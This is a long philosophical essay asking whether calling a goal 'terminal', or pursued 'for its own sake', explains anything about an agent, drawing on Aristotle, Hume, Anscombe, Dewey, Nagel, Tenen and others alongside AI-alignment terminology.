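# Pursuing something "for its own sake": whether the phrase explains anything about an agent's goals

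## What "for its own sake" means, and why it is suspected of saying nothing

Philosophers of action commonly divide an agent's goals into two kinds. An agent pursues some things as means, because it expects them to bring about something else it wants, and other things for their own sake. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have adopted this division and call the first kind instrumental goals and the second terminal goals.

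Suppose Helen and Tom both eat spinach for lunch most days. Helen doesn't particularly like it, but she believes it is good for her health. Tom eats it because he likes the taste. He believes the same claims about vitamins as Helen, but gives his health little thought. Eating spinach is an instrumental goal for Helen and would usually be called a terminal goal for Tom. If asked why they want spinach, Helen will name something else that she wants, while Tom will say that he likes it and have little to add.

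A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, will object that Tom eats spinach as a means to the pleasure of tasting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a man who is woken by a drunk and wants not to yell at him, because he wants to be civil. Philosophers call this a "realizer" desire, because holding his tongue is part of being civil rather than a cause of civility later. Eating spinach he likes is arguably part of enjoying his food in the same way. Either way, Tom's reasons concern only the meal, while Helen's extend to the state of her body years later.

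A goal can also be both terminal and instrumental. The same encyclopedia entry describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and who also knows that he would lose sleep if the child did badly. He still wants it for its own sake, even if that is only part of why he wants it. If Tom began to worry about his blood pressure, he would gain a second reason to eat spinach and keep the first.

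### Three questions in one phrase

People use "for its own sake" in answering three different questions: what is valuable, what an agent values, and what explains the agent's behaviour.

What is valuable is a question for ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone asks why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, perhaps because this gives them pleasure. If the questions continue, the answer is eventually that it just is good. None of these answers describes anyone's motives, and the last could be correct even if nobody cared about other people's needs.

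Valuing is an attitude, and an agent can take it toward almost anything. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear in the same way, although the bear has no value.

What a person values for its own sake does not always explain what she does. A retired teacher may value poetry for its own sake and still read a poem this evening only because her grandson has an exam on it. People also have dispositions that involve no valuing. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but nobody thinks she wants to.

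All three questions come up within a few lines of Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment. The entry discusses what an agent "wants", how a preference is "derived", and how people justify values morally, and it places all of this under metaethics, the study of what goodness is. But Tom's liking for spinach could derive from nothing further and still need justification, for instance if the farm that grows it poisons a river.

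The word "intrinsic" adds to the confusion because philosophers often treat it as the opposite of "instrumental". Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two contrasts. People value final goods as ends and instrumental goods as means. Intrinsic goods have their value in themselves, while extrinsic goods get it from some other source. The first contrast concerns how people value a thing, and the second concerns where its value comes from, so a final good can be extrinsic. Kant, for example, thought that everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but that it is good only when accompanied by a good will. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may value the dress for its own sake rather than for its usefulness, but she does so because of its connection with Diana, which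 is not intrinsic to the dress. They also note that Korsgaard does not always distinguish "valued" from "valuable".

The ambiguity has carried over into writing on AI alignment. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* gives "intrinsic value" as another name for a terminal value, meaning an ultimate goal. A reader who knows the term from ethics could mistake a claim about what a machine pursues for a claim about what is worth pursuing.

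### A largely negative definition

The standard definition in alignment writing comes from Arbital, which describes a terminal preference as one "derived locally rather than by looking at further or distant consequences". The definition relies on a picture of reality as a web of events that cause one another. An event's terminal value depends only on the event itself, or on the history up to it, while its instrumental value depends on what comes later. Adding up instrumental values therefore makes no sense. Helen's walk to the shop, her purchase and her lunch all get their value from the same future health, so a sum would count that health three times.

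Other writers give shorter definitions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls terminal goals ends in themselves and instrumental goals means to an end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, begins by observing that English uses the same word, "want", for wanting to save one's sister's life and wanting to give her penicillin. As a first attempt at distinguishing the two, he counts as terminal whatever is desirable "without conditioning on other consequences".

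The instrumental half of these definitions is informative because it specifies two things, a belief about what leads to what and a further want, and we can check whether Helen has either. The terminal half mostly describes an absence. Its only positive word is "locally", which indicates where to look but not what we would find there.

Taken literally, the negative wording excludes too much. Yudkowsky notes that he would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish to save her therefore depends on consequences, so under this definition it is not terminal. He thinks common sense rejects that result, and he turns from English to a mathematical model. The wording can be partly repaired in English, however, by distinguishing what makes a person want a thing from what would make her give it up. Tom would stop eating spinach if he learned that it was toxic,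 but that does not mean he eats it because it is not toxic.

The stock definition, on which a goal is terminal if people want it apart from its consequences, is also too broad. Langton describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He does not value it for its effects, or not only for them, so it is not a means. He does not value it for its own sake either, since the marriage is what matters to him. Yet the definition would put his ring in the same class as Tom's spinach. Langton concludes that valuing a thing for its effects is only one way of valuing it for the sake of something else. If she is right, people can want a thing apart from its consequences without wanting it for its own sake, and the stock definition does not separate the two.

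"Terminal" is also used more loosely. The wiki's contributors describe a student who studies purely to get a professional qualification, and they call getting a job his terminal value, although most people want a job partly for the pay. They allow that a value can be terminal relative to one goal and instrumental to a higher one. When discussing a future general AI, they reserve the strict sense for the top level of the system's own goals. In the loose sense, "terminal" means little more than the last item listed, and sceptics suspect that the same is true of the strict sense.

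### Redundant, undetectable, or a poor fit

Suppose someone says that Tom wants spinach for its own sake. According to the most widely held family of theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to get it or, in the more careful version, to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Tom meets that condition. So does Helen, who wants spinach for the sake of something else but will walk just as far to the greengrocer's to get it. The condition doesn't distinguish between their reasons for wanting spinach, which raises the doubt that "for its own sake" is **redundant**, adding nothing to "wants it".

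A further doubt is that Helen may not desire spinach at all, but only desire health and intend to eat spinach as part of a plan. If wanting the means is really a kind of intending, then every genuine desire is for something for its own sake, and the phrase adds nothing. A defender can reply that it at least denies that Tom's want serves a further one. That is true, but it informs us about Tom's conduct only if wants that serve no further want work differently from those that do.

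One doubt is that the notion is **undetectable**, meaning that pursuing something for its own sake differs from pursuing it as a means, but no behaviour reveals the difference. A neighbour could watch Helen and Tom for a year and see the same purchases, willingness to pay more in winter, and grumbling when the canteen runs out. A change in behaviour doesn't settle much either. Suppose Tom switches to chard in March. One interpreter could conclude that he has lost his terminal goal, and another that his terminal goal was always variety, and both conclusions can fit what the neighbour saw.

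In an online argument about people who die for a cause, one participant complained that you can identify a terminal goal from any life history, but you can't predict anything. To this participant, explaining a martyr's death by saying that survival had never been her terminal goal sounded like a just-so story. An opponent replied that people have several terminal values, that these regularly conflict, and that "terminal" does not mean "most important". This reply deals with the martyr's case, since she may have wanted to live for its own sake but wanted something else more. It answers the general complaint less well, because an interpreter who can assign several terminal goals, and weigh them after the event, can fit any life even more easily than one who can assign only one.

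The remaining doubt is that the distinction is a **poor fit** for real goals. Suppose Helen keeps to her regime for fifteen years. By now she misses spinach on holiday, cooks it for guests and is put out when the shop has none, but she still says, sincerely, that she eats it for her health. Does she have one goal or two? Answering "a bit of both", as one can with the father and his child, doesn't help, because that assumes she has two goals, which is the point in doubt.

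Even people who rely on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values concede that it may not fit humans well. According to the alignment wiki, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains turn the two into a "mishmash of things-with-conditional-value", and that people probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose. He still thinks the distinction is sharp in an ideal decision-maker, and that humans are bad at keeping track of it. The sceptic thinks that an ideal no actual agent resembles does not explain any actual agent, and some critics within alignment add that means tend to become ends.

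A critic cannot consistently hold all three doubts in their strongest form. If "for its own sake" adds nothing to "wants it", then there is no difference between Helen and Tom for their behaviour to hide. And a critic needs some grasp of what the two classes are to find that real goals don't sort into them. The doubts work better as alternatives, each applying to a different reading of the phrase, so answering one may leave the others unanswered.

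### A standard for explanatory content

A claim about an agent's goals has explanatory content if it lets us predict or explain something we otherwise could not. To apply this test to "for its own sake", we can compare two agents who differ only in that one wants a thing for its own sake and the other wants it only as a means. The phrase has explanatory content if there is a circumstance we can describe in which the two would behave differently. Otherwise, it only marks where the explanation stopped and gives no information about the agent.

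We have to give the description before we see the behaviour, or both interpreters of Tom's chard could claim success. The description also can't rely on the phrase "for its own sake". "They would differ wherever they act on what they want for its own sake" is true but useless, because we can't tell from it where they would differ.

Helen and Tom cannot be strictly "alike in everything else". They can share their beliefs about nutrition, their budgets and the strength of their present wish for spinach, but not every other want, because Helen's wish for spinach depends on a wish for health that Tom hardly has. The comparison must therefore hold everything fixed except what the wish for spinach depends on. An obvious test is to suppose that both change their beliefs about what spinach does for the body.

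The standard requires only that such a circumstance exist, even if no experimenter could arrange it. A difference that appeared only in a circumstance no one could arrange would answer the charge of redundancy but do little to answer the charge of undetectability.

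## Whether chains of reasons must end in something wanted for itself

If someone asks Helen why she eats spinach, she will say that it is good for her health. If asked why she wants to be healthy, she can probably answer that too. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued that her answers must end in something she wants for its own sake. If they are right, everyone who has a reason to do anything has at least one terminal goal, and we can know this without observing anyone's behavior.

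### The regress argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that craftsmen make bridles for the sake of riding, and cavalrymen ride for the sake of victory. He argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and their desire would be "empty and vain".

*Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), presents the same thought as a conversation. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he cannot give any reason. He might instead say that he needs health to work, works for money, and wants money for the pleasure it buys. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure, because it is impossible that "one thing can always be a reason, why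 another is desired".

Neither of them sets out the argument in steps, but it seems to need the following:

1. People want some things for the sake of others, and have reasons to want them.
2. When a person wants one thing only for the sake of another, her reason for wanting the first depends on her having a reason to want the second, or on her wanting the second for its own sake.
3. If we trace her reasons, the series goes on for ever, returns to something already in it, or reaches something that she does not want merely for the sake of something else.
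4. A series that goes on for ever gives her no reason to want anything in it.
5. A series that only goes round in a circle gives her none either.
6. So anyone who has a reason to want something wants at least one thing for its own sake.

Aristotle and Hume mean different things by the fourth premise. Aristotle complains that endless desire would be pointless, a worry that Harry Frankfurt and David Schmidtz have since developed into accounts of why people need ends at all. But a person could presumably act on pointless desires. Hume claims that nobody could have an endless series of reasons. His version bears more directly on what explains behaviour, because it is about which wants a person can have rather than whether those wants make sense.

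### What the argument does not prove

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that each chain has an end, not that all chains have the same one. Helen may eat spinach to be healthy, and want to be healthy so that she can live without pain, but go to choir practice on Thursdays to sing Bach well, with no further aim. "Every chain has an end" (∀c ∃e) does not imply "every chain has the same end" (∃e ∀c), just as the fact that every child has a mother does not imply that one woman is the mother of every child.

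The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suspected Aristotle of making this slip, but his wording is more careful. He says what would follow *if* there is some end for which we want everything else, and later allows that there may be more than one. He argues separately that happiness is the most final end, because nobody chooses it for the sake of anything else and it is enough by itself to make life desirable. Hume does not claim there is a single end either. Just after discussing pain and pleasure, he adds virtue, which he thinks people want "without fee and reward".

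A chain can also pass through a goal that is both terminal and instrumental, like the father's wish for his child to do well. Aristotle says this of honour, pleasure, reason and virtue, since people choose them for the sake of happiness but would still choose them if nothing resulted. So even if someone can answer a further "why?", her previous answer may have named something she also wants for itself.

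The regress argument also doesn't show that the thing at the end is special. Every finite queue has a last person, but she may be last only because her bus was late. Reeve, a translator of Aristotle, quotes a definition from Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* on which an end is "the best and last thing" for whose sake people do the rest. The regress argument can establish only that something is last. It takes a separate argument to show that this thing is also the best, or has some other quality that explains why the questions stop there.

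Hume thinks people want the last thing in a chain of reasons because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection", which he traces to the constitution of animals. A man can't give a reason for hating pain, but on this account his hatred still has a cause, which a physiologist could investigate. Sceptics who take "for its own sake" to mean "and here the explanation stops" are therefore not quite right, because the man's own reasons end there but other kinds of explanation can continue. However, Hume's appeal to sentiment is a psychological claim that he adds to the regress argument. Someone who thought the last step was always a habit could accept that the chain ends but reject his account of why.

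### Endless chains and loops

A family might own a large house for centuries even though none of them likes living there. Each owner repairs the roof so that the next can inherit the house, and each heir wants the house only to pass it on. Every owner can say why he wants the roof to last, but the chain of reasons never reaches something wanted for itself.

The main argument against an endless chain of reasons is that a means has only the importance it gets from its end. If a woman asks her neighbour for ten pounds, and he has to borrow it from his neighbour, who has to borrow it too, she will get the money only if somebody in the street has ten pounds, however long the street is. In formal decision problems, one can prove a counterpart of this, that value is zero if there is no reward for it to derive from.

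Someone who believes in endless chains could deny that importance only gets passed along. Some philosophers of knowledge hold that an infinite series of reasons with no first member can justify a belief, and one could say the same about wants. But this is hard to accept in the case of the house. Hearing about the fortieth heir doesn't make the repairs seem more worthwhile than hearing about the fourth. If the family seems sensible, it is probably because we suspect they care about the unbroken line of ownership, which they would then want for its own sake. A simpler defence of Hume's claim that endless series are impossible is that people have finite minds. An owner could at most have a rule for producing the next answer, and we could then ask why he follows the rule.

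Loops are easier to find in ordinary life. Hume's man wants health for his work and work for money, and he may well spend the money on doctors to stay healthy. A runner may run to stay fit and want to stay fit so that she can run. If she wanted each only for the sake of the other, neither would have any value of its own to pass on to the other, but few people are in that position. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, imagines a people devoted to preserving life and extending knowledge. Each goal can serve the other, as when medical research saves lives, but they think that neither needs a further purpose, so both goals are terminal even though they form a loop.

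We could tell these loops apart by seeing what happened if a link broke. If the runner wanted fitness only for running, an injury that permanently ended her running would leave her no reason to stay fit. Gosling's people, however, would go on studying the stars even after learning that astronomy saves no lives.

A defender of loops may say that the runner really wants a whole athletic life, of which running and fitness are parts. That is probably true of many runners, but then the runner wants the athletic life for its own sake, and her reasons have an end after all. The move is also suspiciously easy, because we can treat any collection of wants as parts of a larger whole that the agent wants. Saying that she wants the whole only renames the loop unless we can also say what she would do to keep the whole together.

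### Dewey's provisional ends

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that a person's end is settled before she starts to deliberate. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he argues that people form ends in response to particular troubles, and revise them as they find out what means the ends require. In his example, a doctor examines a patient, finds out what is wrong and aims to put it right, rather than working backwards from an idea of perfect health. Her general idea of health comes from many such cases. The patient's recovery then becomes a means to whatever he does next. Dewey expected critics to say that this leads to an infinite regress. He replied that deliberation can stop when the person finds something that would deal with the trouble, so it doesn't need an ultimate end.

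Dewey also thought that desires cannot be the origin of conduct, because conduct begins before them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he observed that children are constantly in motion even when they have no purpose and no sense that they lack anything. Experience can direct their impulses toward various ends, whereas a desire already has a fixed end.

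Dewey accepted that people enjoy things for themselves. In an earlier chapter, *Educational Values*, he describes a man who enjoys talking with his friends at one time and hearing a symphony at another. Each is an intrinsic value for which nothing else can substitute, and the man doesn't need to ask which is better until they conflict. He then has to compare them as means to some further end. The commentator McDonald explains that Dewey distinguished valuing present goods from "valuation", which people need when something is lacking or under threat. But Dewey's account of comparison restarts the regress, because if the man needs a further end to compare the symphony with the conversation, he would need another to assess that end.

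Dewey retells Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork to ridicule people who fix on an end without regard to the means. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. They should stop, but they could do so and still like pork as much as before. The story therefore shows that they had a bad plan, but leaves open whether they wanted pork for its own sake.

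The best reply to Dewey is that people can only have a reason to revise an end if they care about something else. Suppose Helen decides to run a marathon, finds that the training would take up every evening, and settles for a ten-kilometre race because she wants to spend her evenings with her daughter. If she had cared only about the marathon, nothing she learned about the means could have given her a reason to choose the shorter race. Eames similarly asks what connects the experience of valuing with the thinking that follows it, and whether Dewey adequately explained the connection. If what Helen enjoyed had no bearing on her thinking, she would have no standard for revising her ends.

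Dewey can respond that Helen may one day revise her wish for those evenings too, especially as her daughter will soon be sixteen. The reply shows that every revision relies on some standard, but it doesn't follow that all revisions rely on the same one. Anscombe suspected Aristotle of making that slip. So whenever Helen deliberates, she wants something that she is not treating only as a means, but next year it may be something else, and learning what she has to give up for it may be part of why it changes. The regress argument does not support the idea that terminal goals are permanent.

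### Anscombe's last answer

The chains so far have ended in one more thing the person wants, but Anscombe thought the last answer was of a different kind. In her book *Intention* (1957), she works out what someone is doing by repeatedly asking "Why?". For example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to supply a house with water, and supplies the water to poison the people inside. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* notes that such answers often give further descriptions of the same action, and that the series shows an order among them.

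Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, illustrates the end of such a series with an amusement park. A man is queuing to get a ticket so that he can ride the roller coaster. If someone asks why he wants to ride it, he will say that it's fun. "Fun" describes what is attractive about riding, not a further action that he will perform by means of the ride. Anscombe called this sort of description a "desirability characterisation". Asking what he wants fun for makes no sense, but one can still ask what is fun about a roller coaster. He may say that it's thrilling, and then explain how the thrill differs from that of writing a dangerous newspaper article. Millgram thinks that people can extend this second kind of questioning as far as they like.

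Anscombe imagines a man who gives no such description. He says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. She thinks that we do not yet understand him, and that anyone would try to find out what he sees in it. He might enjoy it, regard it as a symbol, or want to have something of his own. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that he see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong to think that the mud has this good feature, but the feature has to be a real form of good.

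If she is right, the last answer can be quite informative. Suppose that one man wants a saucer of mud because he likes the smell of riverbanks, and another because he likes the deep brown colour. In the dark, only the first would still want his saucer, and odourless brown clay would satisfy only the second. We can predict this from "likes the smell" and "likes the colour", so those descriptions have explanatory content. Both men want the mud for its own sake, so that phrase doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, if we know that Tom likes the taste of spinach, we can guess that he might enjoy chard and would leave spinach that had been boiled to a grey pulp. We couldn't guess either from knowing only that he wants spinach for its own sake.

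### "I just want it"

People often do just want things, though, and Anscombe accepts this for some actions. A man may stand on tiptoe to see whether he can reach a spot on the wall and, if asked why, truthfully say he had no particular reason. Millgram reads her as holding that this can happen occasionally but could not be true of most of what people do. Her requirement applies to reasoned action, so the man with the mud becomes a problem for her once he makes plans, such as taking a train to the estuary with a saucer in his bag.

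Gosling gives a more ordinary case, in which a man on holiday wanders round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If someone asks him what he wants breakfast for, the question surprises him. He may agree that breakfast is enjoyable, or that it keeps him going through the morning, but neither had occurred to him. Breakfast is just what he has in the mornings. He has a reason to look for a restaurant, so his search is not like reaching for the spot on the wall, yet his reasons end in something he had never thought of as good. Anscombe could count "it's breakfast" as a desirability characterisation, but then she would have to count "it's lunch" and "it's tea" as well, and the requirement would rule out very little.

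Gosling suggests that another man might have thought about the matter and decided that breakfast is important for its own sake. He can't say what it is good for either, but he is shocked that anyone would ask. Both men's reasons end at breakfast, and the regress argument does not distinguish between them. But in a country where nobody eats before noon, the first man would probably drift out of the habit, while the second would probably bring his own breakfast.

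Gosling also doubts that a description such as "healthy" ends questions about why someone wants something. Suppose a man who loves lobster becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable. He orders a nut cutlet instead and explains that it is healthy. Anyone who accepted this as his final answer would mistake him for a hypochondriac, when he wants healthy food for the pleasure of eating it. Gosling concludes that health seems a natural place to stop mainly because everyone is used to people wanting it.

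"It's fun" is a better answer, but only to some questions. In another of Gosling's examples, a chess pupil keeps trying to move his knight. His teacher could ask why in order to learn his immediate purpose, to make him think about strategy, or to find out what attracts him. The pupil imagines knights in armour leaping over castles and finds the move thrilling. This would satisfy a teacher who wondered about the attraction, but not one who wants to know whether the boy has a plan.

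The people who live for life and knowledge are the most serious difficulty for Anscombe. They reason carefully and have a clear order of priorities, with knowledge first. But they have no words for attraction or revulsion, only for pursuit and avoidance, and if someone asks what is attractive about staying alive, they do not understand the question. Gosling admits they are rather chilling, but he can't see that they have made a mistake. He thinks anyone who denies that intelligent beings could simply accept certain goals needs to give an argument.

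A follower of Anscombe might reply that we understand these people only because we already know what is good about life and knowledge. To test this, we can imagine that they collect saucers of mud instead, and plan for it just as carefully, surveying estuaries and keeping spare saucers. Anscombe seems right that we would not see the point. But after a month among them we could predict fairly well what they would do if the river flooded or the price of saucers doubled. We may need to see something good in a goal to understand why anyone would bother with it, but we can predict how people will pursue it without seeing anything good in it.

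The regress argument shows slightly more than that explanation stops somewhere. If endless series and closed loops give no reasons, as seems likely, a person who acts for reasons wants something not merely as a means. She would have no reason to give that thing up just because she stopped expecting it to lead to something else, whereas Helen would have such a reason to give up spinach. This is a real difference, but we can't tell from the argument which of her wants is like this, and the man looking for breakfast may have such a want purely out of habit. To learn more about either of them, we would have to study the person to find out what they feel or find attractive, which is the kind of claim that Hume and Anscombe add.

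## What valuing something for its own sake consists in

If the regress argument works, a person who acts for reasons has at least one goal that she does not pursue merely as a means. But her attitude toward that goal may consist only in wanting it and wanting nothing further from it. Some philosophers think that the word "want" explains very little, and if they are right, adding "for its own sake" may not help.

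### Desires that come free with the action

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that saying someone wanted to do something need not explain why he did it. His opponents held that every reason for acting must start from a desire the agent already has, since whenever someone does something intentionally, we can truly say that he wanted to do it. Nagel agreed that we can always say this, but didn't think it proved their view. Suppose a man saves money because he will need it when he is old. He wants to provide for his old age, but we say so because he is saving for it. He may not have had that desire beforehand, and the thought that he would need the money may have been enough to make him save.

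Nagel distinguished "motivated" desires, which we have for reasons, from unmotivated ones such as hunger. Lack of food causes hunger, but nobody gets hungry for a reason. A hungry woman who finds her fridge empty and wants to go shopping has a reason for wanting to go, and whatever explains that desire also explains why she goes.

Psychological egoism, the theory that people act only in their own interest, has a similar weakness. Schmidtz points out in *Choosing Ends* (2008) that egoists sometimes explain why soldiers die for their country by saying the soldiers were after "psychic rewards". After that amendment, nothing anyone does could refute the theory, so we can't use it to predict whether Scrooge will buy Bob Cratchit a turkey.

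"For its own sake" could also fail to explain anything. Suppose a retired postman walks to the harbour every morning. His neighbours conclude that he wants to. They look for a purpose, but he doesn't fish, he meets nobody there, and his doctor has never told him to exercise. So they add that he wants to go there for its own sake. If that means only that they looked for a purpose and found none, adding it teaches them nothing about the postman.

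The phrase does tell us a little more than "he wanted to", though, because the claim that someone wants a particular thing for its own sake can be false even when he acts to get it. Helen's buying spinach guarantees that she wanted to buy it, at least in Nagel's thin sense, but she didn't want it for its own sake. The neighbours would have to withdraw their claim if they discovered that the postman was watching for his brother's ship. If the regress argument is sound, anyone who acts for reasons wants *something* for its own sake, so saying only that much about a person tells us about as little as "he must have wanted to".

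Nagel's distinction also helps us avoid confusing having no further purpose with having no reason. A passer-by who pulls a stranger's hand off a hot stove wants him not to be burned, and her reason is that it would hurt him. Her desire is motivated in Nagel's sense, yet she may want nothing further from the rescue. So if valuing something for its own sake involves more than lacking a further purpose, the rest may lie in the reasons a person has.

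### The reasons behind the response

In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) arrives at an account of this kind after finding exceptions to several more obvious ones. Family heirlooms seem to be an exception to the view that people value means only on some condition and other things unconditionally, for the same reason as Princess Diana's dress. A cyclist may admire her bicycle for the very design that makes it fast, which is an exception to the view that people value means for their usefulness and other things regardless of it.

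The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed that valuing a thing for its own sake involves a lasting disposition to feel something toward it, and that purely instrumental valuing does not. Tenen replies with the example of a driver who values his car only as a means of getting around. When it breaks down just after a repair, he scowls at it and slams the bonnet, even though the family has another car he can use. Some emotions, such as grief, do seem to be felt only for things people value for themselves. But people also value pleasant tastes for themselves, and hardly anyone grieves when one fades.

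Valuing something for its own sake doesn't consist in treating it as irreplaceable, either. In another of Tenen's examples, Candace has lost a ring that her partner inherited from his grandmother. She cares about it only because holding it brings him joy, but no other ring would do. And someone who enjoys a song on the radio for its own sake may be content to hear the same recording again later.

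People protect, seek out and share the things they value, whether they value them for their own sake or for the sake of something else. Tenen therefore thinks we should ask why they do so. On his account, a person values a thing *non-finally*, or for the sake of something else, when she is disposed to see reasons for responding to it in these ways because she wants it to contribute to something else, either as a cause or as a part. She values it *finally*, or for its own sake, when at least some of the reasons she is disposed to see do not come from such a desire. Candace values the ring non-finally. She may search under the floorboards just as hard as her partner does, but she would have no reason to look for it if he stopped caring about it.

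Tenen's definition of non-final valuing requires both a desire and a reason that the person accepts. A window shopper may love the idea of wearing an expensive coat without taking this as a reason to buy it, so she doesn't value the coat for the sake of wearing it. A student may judge that he ought to spend the evening in the library to prepare for an exam but have no wish to go. Tenen thinks he doesn't value the library for the sake of his exam either. The account also covers things people never think about, such as the wiring in a fridge, because the owner would want to repair it if she learned it was faulty.

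The most serious objection to this account is that, like the stock definition, it describes final valuing only by what it lacks. Tenen admits that his description is "merely negative", and sees this as mostly an advantage, because people who disagree about whether heirlooms, pleasures or states of affairs have final value can all accept it. But an account designed to be neutral can't do much to remove the redundancy doubt.

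A referee for the journal raised a related difficulty about love. A man who loves a woman wants to spend time with her, which requires her to be there. So all his reasons for seeking her out might involve wanting her to contribute to something else, their time together. Tenen replies that we can ask why he wants that time. He values her for her own sake if he wants it because she is who she is, but for the sake of his happiness if he can only answer that it makes him happy. This seems right, but it makes the distinction depend on which reasons he would accept, and he may not be a good judge of that.

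It would also be hard to discover someone's final values using this account alone. To decide what the fridge owner values non-finally, Tenen imagines her learning new facts while everything she values for its own sake stays the same. We would therefore need to know some of her final values before we could work out which of her other concerns depend on them. This doesn't undermine the distinction itself, because her concerns could depend on one another in a definite way even if no observer could work out how.

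### Acting for the sake of something that is not a goal

Tenen treats all valuing as either final or non-final. If Rudolph, in Langton's example, looks after his wedding ring because of his marriage, and doesn't want the ring to do anything for the marriage, then Tenen's account implies that he values the ring for its own sake, which Langton denied.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, would put Rudolph's attitude in a separate category. He describes someone who similarly treasures a scarf as a token of a friendship, though the person rarely wears it and owns warmer ones. Sylvan concludes that whether someone wants a thing as a means is a different question from whether the want depends on valuing something else.

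He also thinks that philosophers have failed to distinguish "in order to" from "for the sake of". A person does one thing in order to bring about another. But people also act for the sake of a friend, or of equality, and neither is a result that an action could produce. Suppose someone wants to respect his flatmate's privacy, and so knocks before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, rather than an attempt to increase the amount of respect for privacy in the flat.

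This difference can affect what people do. Suppose someone could shame five careless neighbours into knocking in future by barging in on his flatmate once. He would have a good reason to do it if he knocks in order to increase respect for privacy, but if he knocks for the sake of his flatmate's privacy, he would probably still knock, even though the neighbours wouldn't change.

Sylvan applies the same idea to the steps of an activity. When a man builds a toy house out of blocks for fun, laying each block is already part of the building, not a means to a house. Sylvan thinks that he wants the parts of the activity for themselves, although he wants them because they belong to the whole. He would presumably turn down a finished toy house, whereas a father who had promised his son one by teatime might be delighted to get it. But on Tenen's account, wanting a part for the sake of the whole is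 one way of wanting it for the sake of something else. Sylvan and Tenen can agree on what the two men would do, so their disagreement is largely about whether to describe the first man as wanting the parts "for their own sake".

A person can also come to want something for its own sake by reasoning, so the phrase need not mark where their reasoning began. A diner who wants something light and vegetarian sees that a salad is the only such dish on the menu, thinks it would be very nice, and decides to have it. Sylvan thinks the diner may now want the salad for its own sake, although a more general wish led to it. An earlier draft made the same point about morality. A person who wants to do what is right for its own sake may realise that a particular act is right, and come to want to do that act for its own sake too.

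Sylvan wants to go further and do without instrumental rationality altogether. In his picture, a rational person's values are at the top, and she forms intentions for their sake. Someone who values equality and liberty might intend to treat other people as democratic equals. She then works out what this involves and what it requires first, and forms narrower intentions accordingly. The relation "for the sake of" connects every level, where most philosophers would use the relation between means and ends.

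Sylvan's main argument is about alienation. If it were rational to intend an action simply as a means, he argues, the clearest examples would be people who act only for an incentive and see no value in what they are doing, such as some factory workers. But these people have to manipulate themselves into acting, and can feel almost as if they were operating their own hands like puppets. Sylvan thinks this happens because they treat their own actions as means, and that rationality could not genuinely require them to do so.

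But a father who takes dull night shifts to pay for his daughter's operation is also working as a means to something else, and he may not feel alienated. Sylvan could say that he works for her sake and that the shifts therefore share in the value of helping her, but they are still a means to getting the money. Caring about what the money is for seems to protect him from alienation, so the factory worker's alienation may come from lacking such an end rather than from treating work as a means.

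Some philosophers would object more fundamentally that no action is possible without means and ends. Mylonaki (2018) describes a group influenced by Anscombe who look for the source of instrumental norms in the nature of intentional action, which they understand as a process that will reach its end if all goes well. Anscombe herself called the order among a person's answers to "Why?" a "calculative order". Sylvan agrees that there is an order but denies that it is calculative, since an action can have parts and preconditions without having means. This works well for the toy house but is less convincing for a woman who swallows a bitter pill to relieve a headache. Swallowing the pill is not part of being free of pain, and calling it a precondition seems to leave out that it is supposed to cure her.

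Sylvan claims less than his title suggests. He argues that people *could* reason without treating anything they do as a means, and he allows that those who live under capitalism may reason instrumentally most of the time. The phrase "for the sake of" also explains little unless we know what follows it, since Sylvan is happy to apply it even to someone who goes to the fridge for the sake of getting milk. We can predict what the flatmate will do because we know that he cares about her privacy and respects it rather than trying to maximise it.

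### What final ends are good for

Sylvan remarks that someone who went to the fridge for milk, and could find no further point in getting it, would begin to feel lost. Harry Frankfurt had already, in 1992, made this kind of experience central to an account of why people need final ends. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009) begins with the usual picture, in which means get their value from the ends they serve, and argues that ends are useful too. Without final ends, nothing a person did would have a point, and she would be bored, which Frankfurt considers a dulling of the mind as well as an unpleasant feeling. She therefore needs final ends partly because they give her something worth doing.

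Frankfurt imagines a life in which the only meaningful activity is pressing a button that does an enormous amount of good. He thinks it would be less meaningful than a life devoted to a lesser end that required complex and varied activity. If he is right, someone choosing what to devote herself to has a reason to consider how she would spend her days as well as what she would achieve. That would reverse the usual order of deliberation, in which a person settles on an end first and then looks for the easiest way to reach it.

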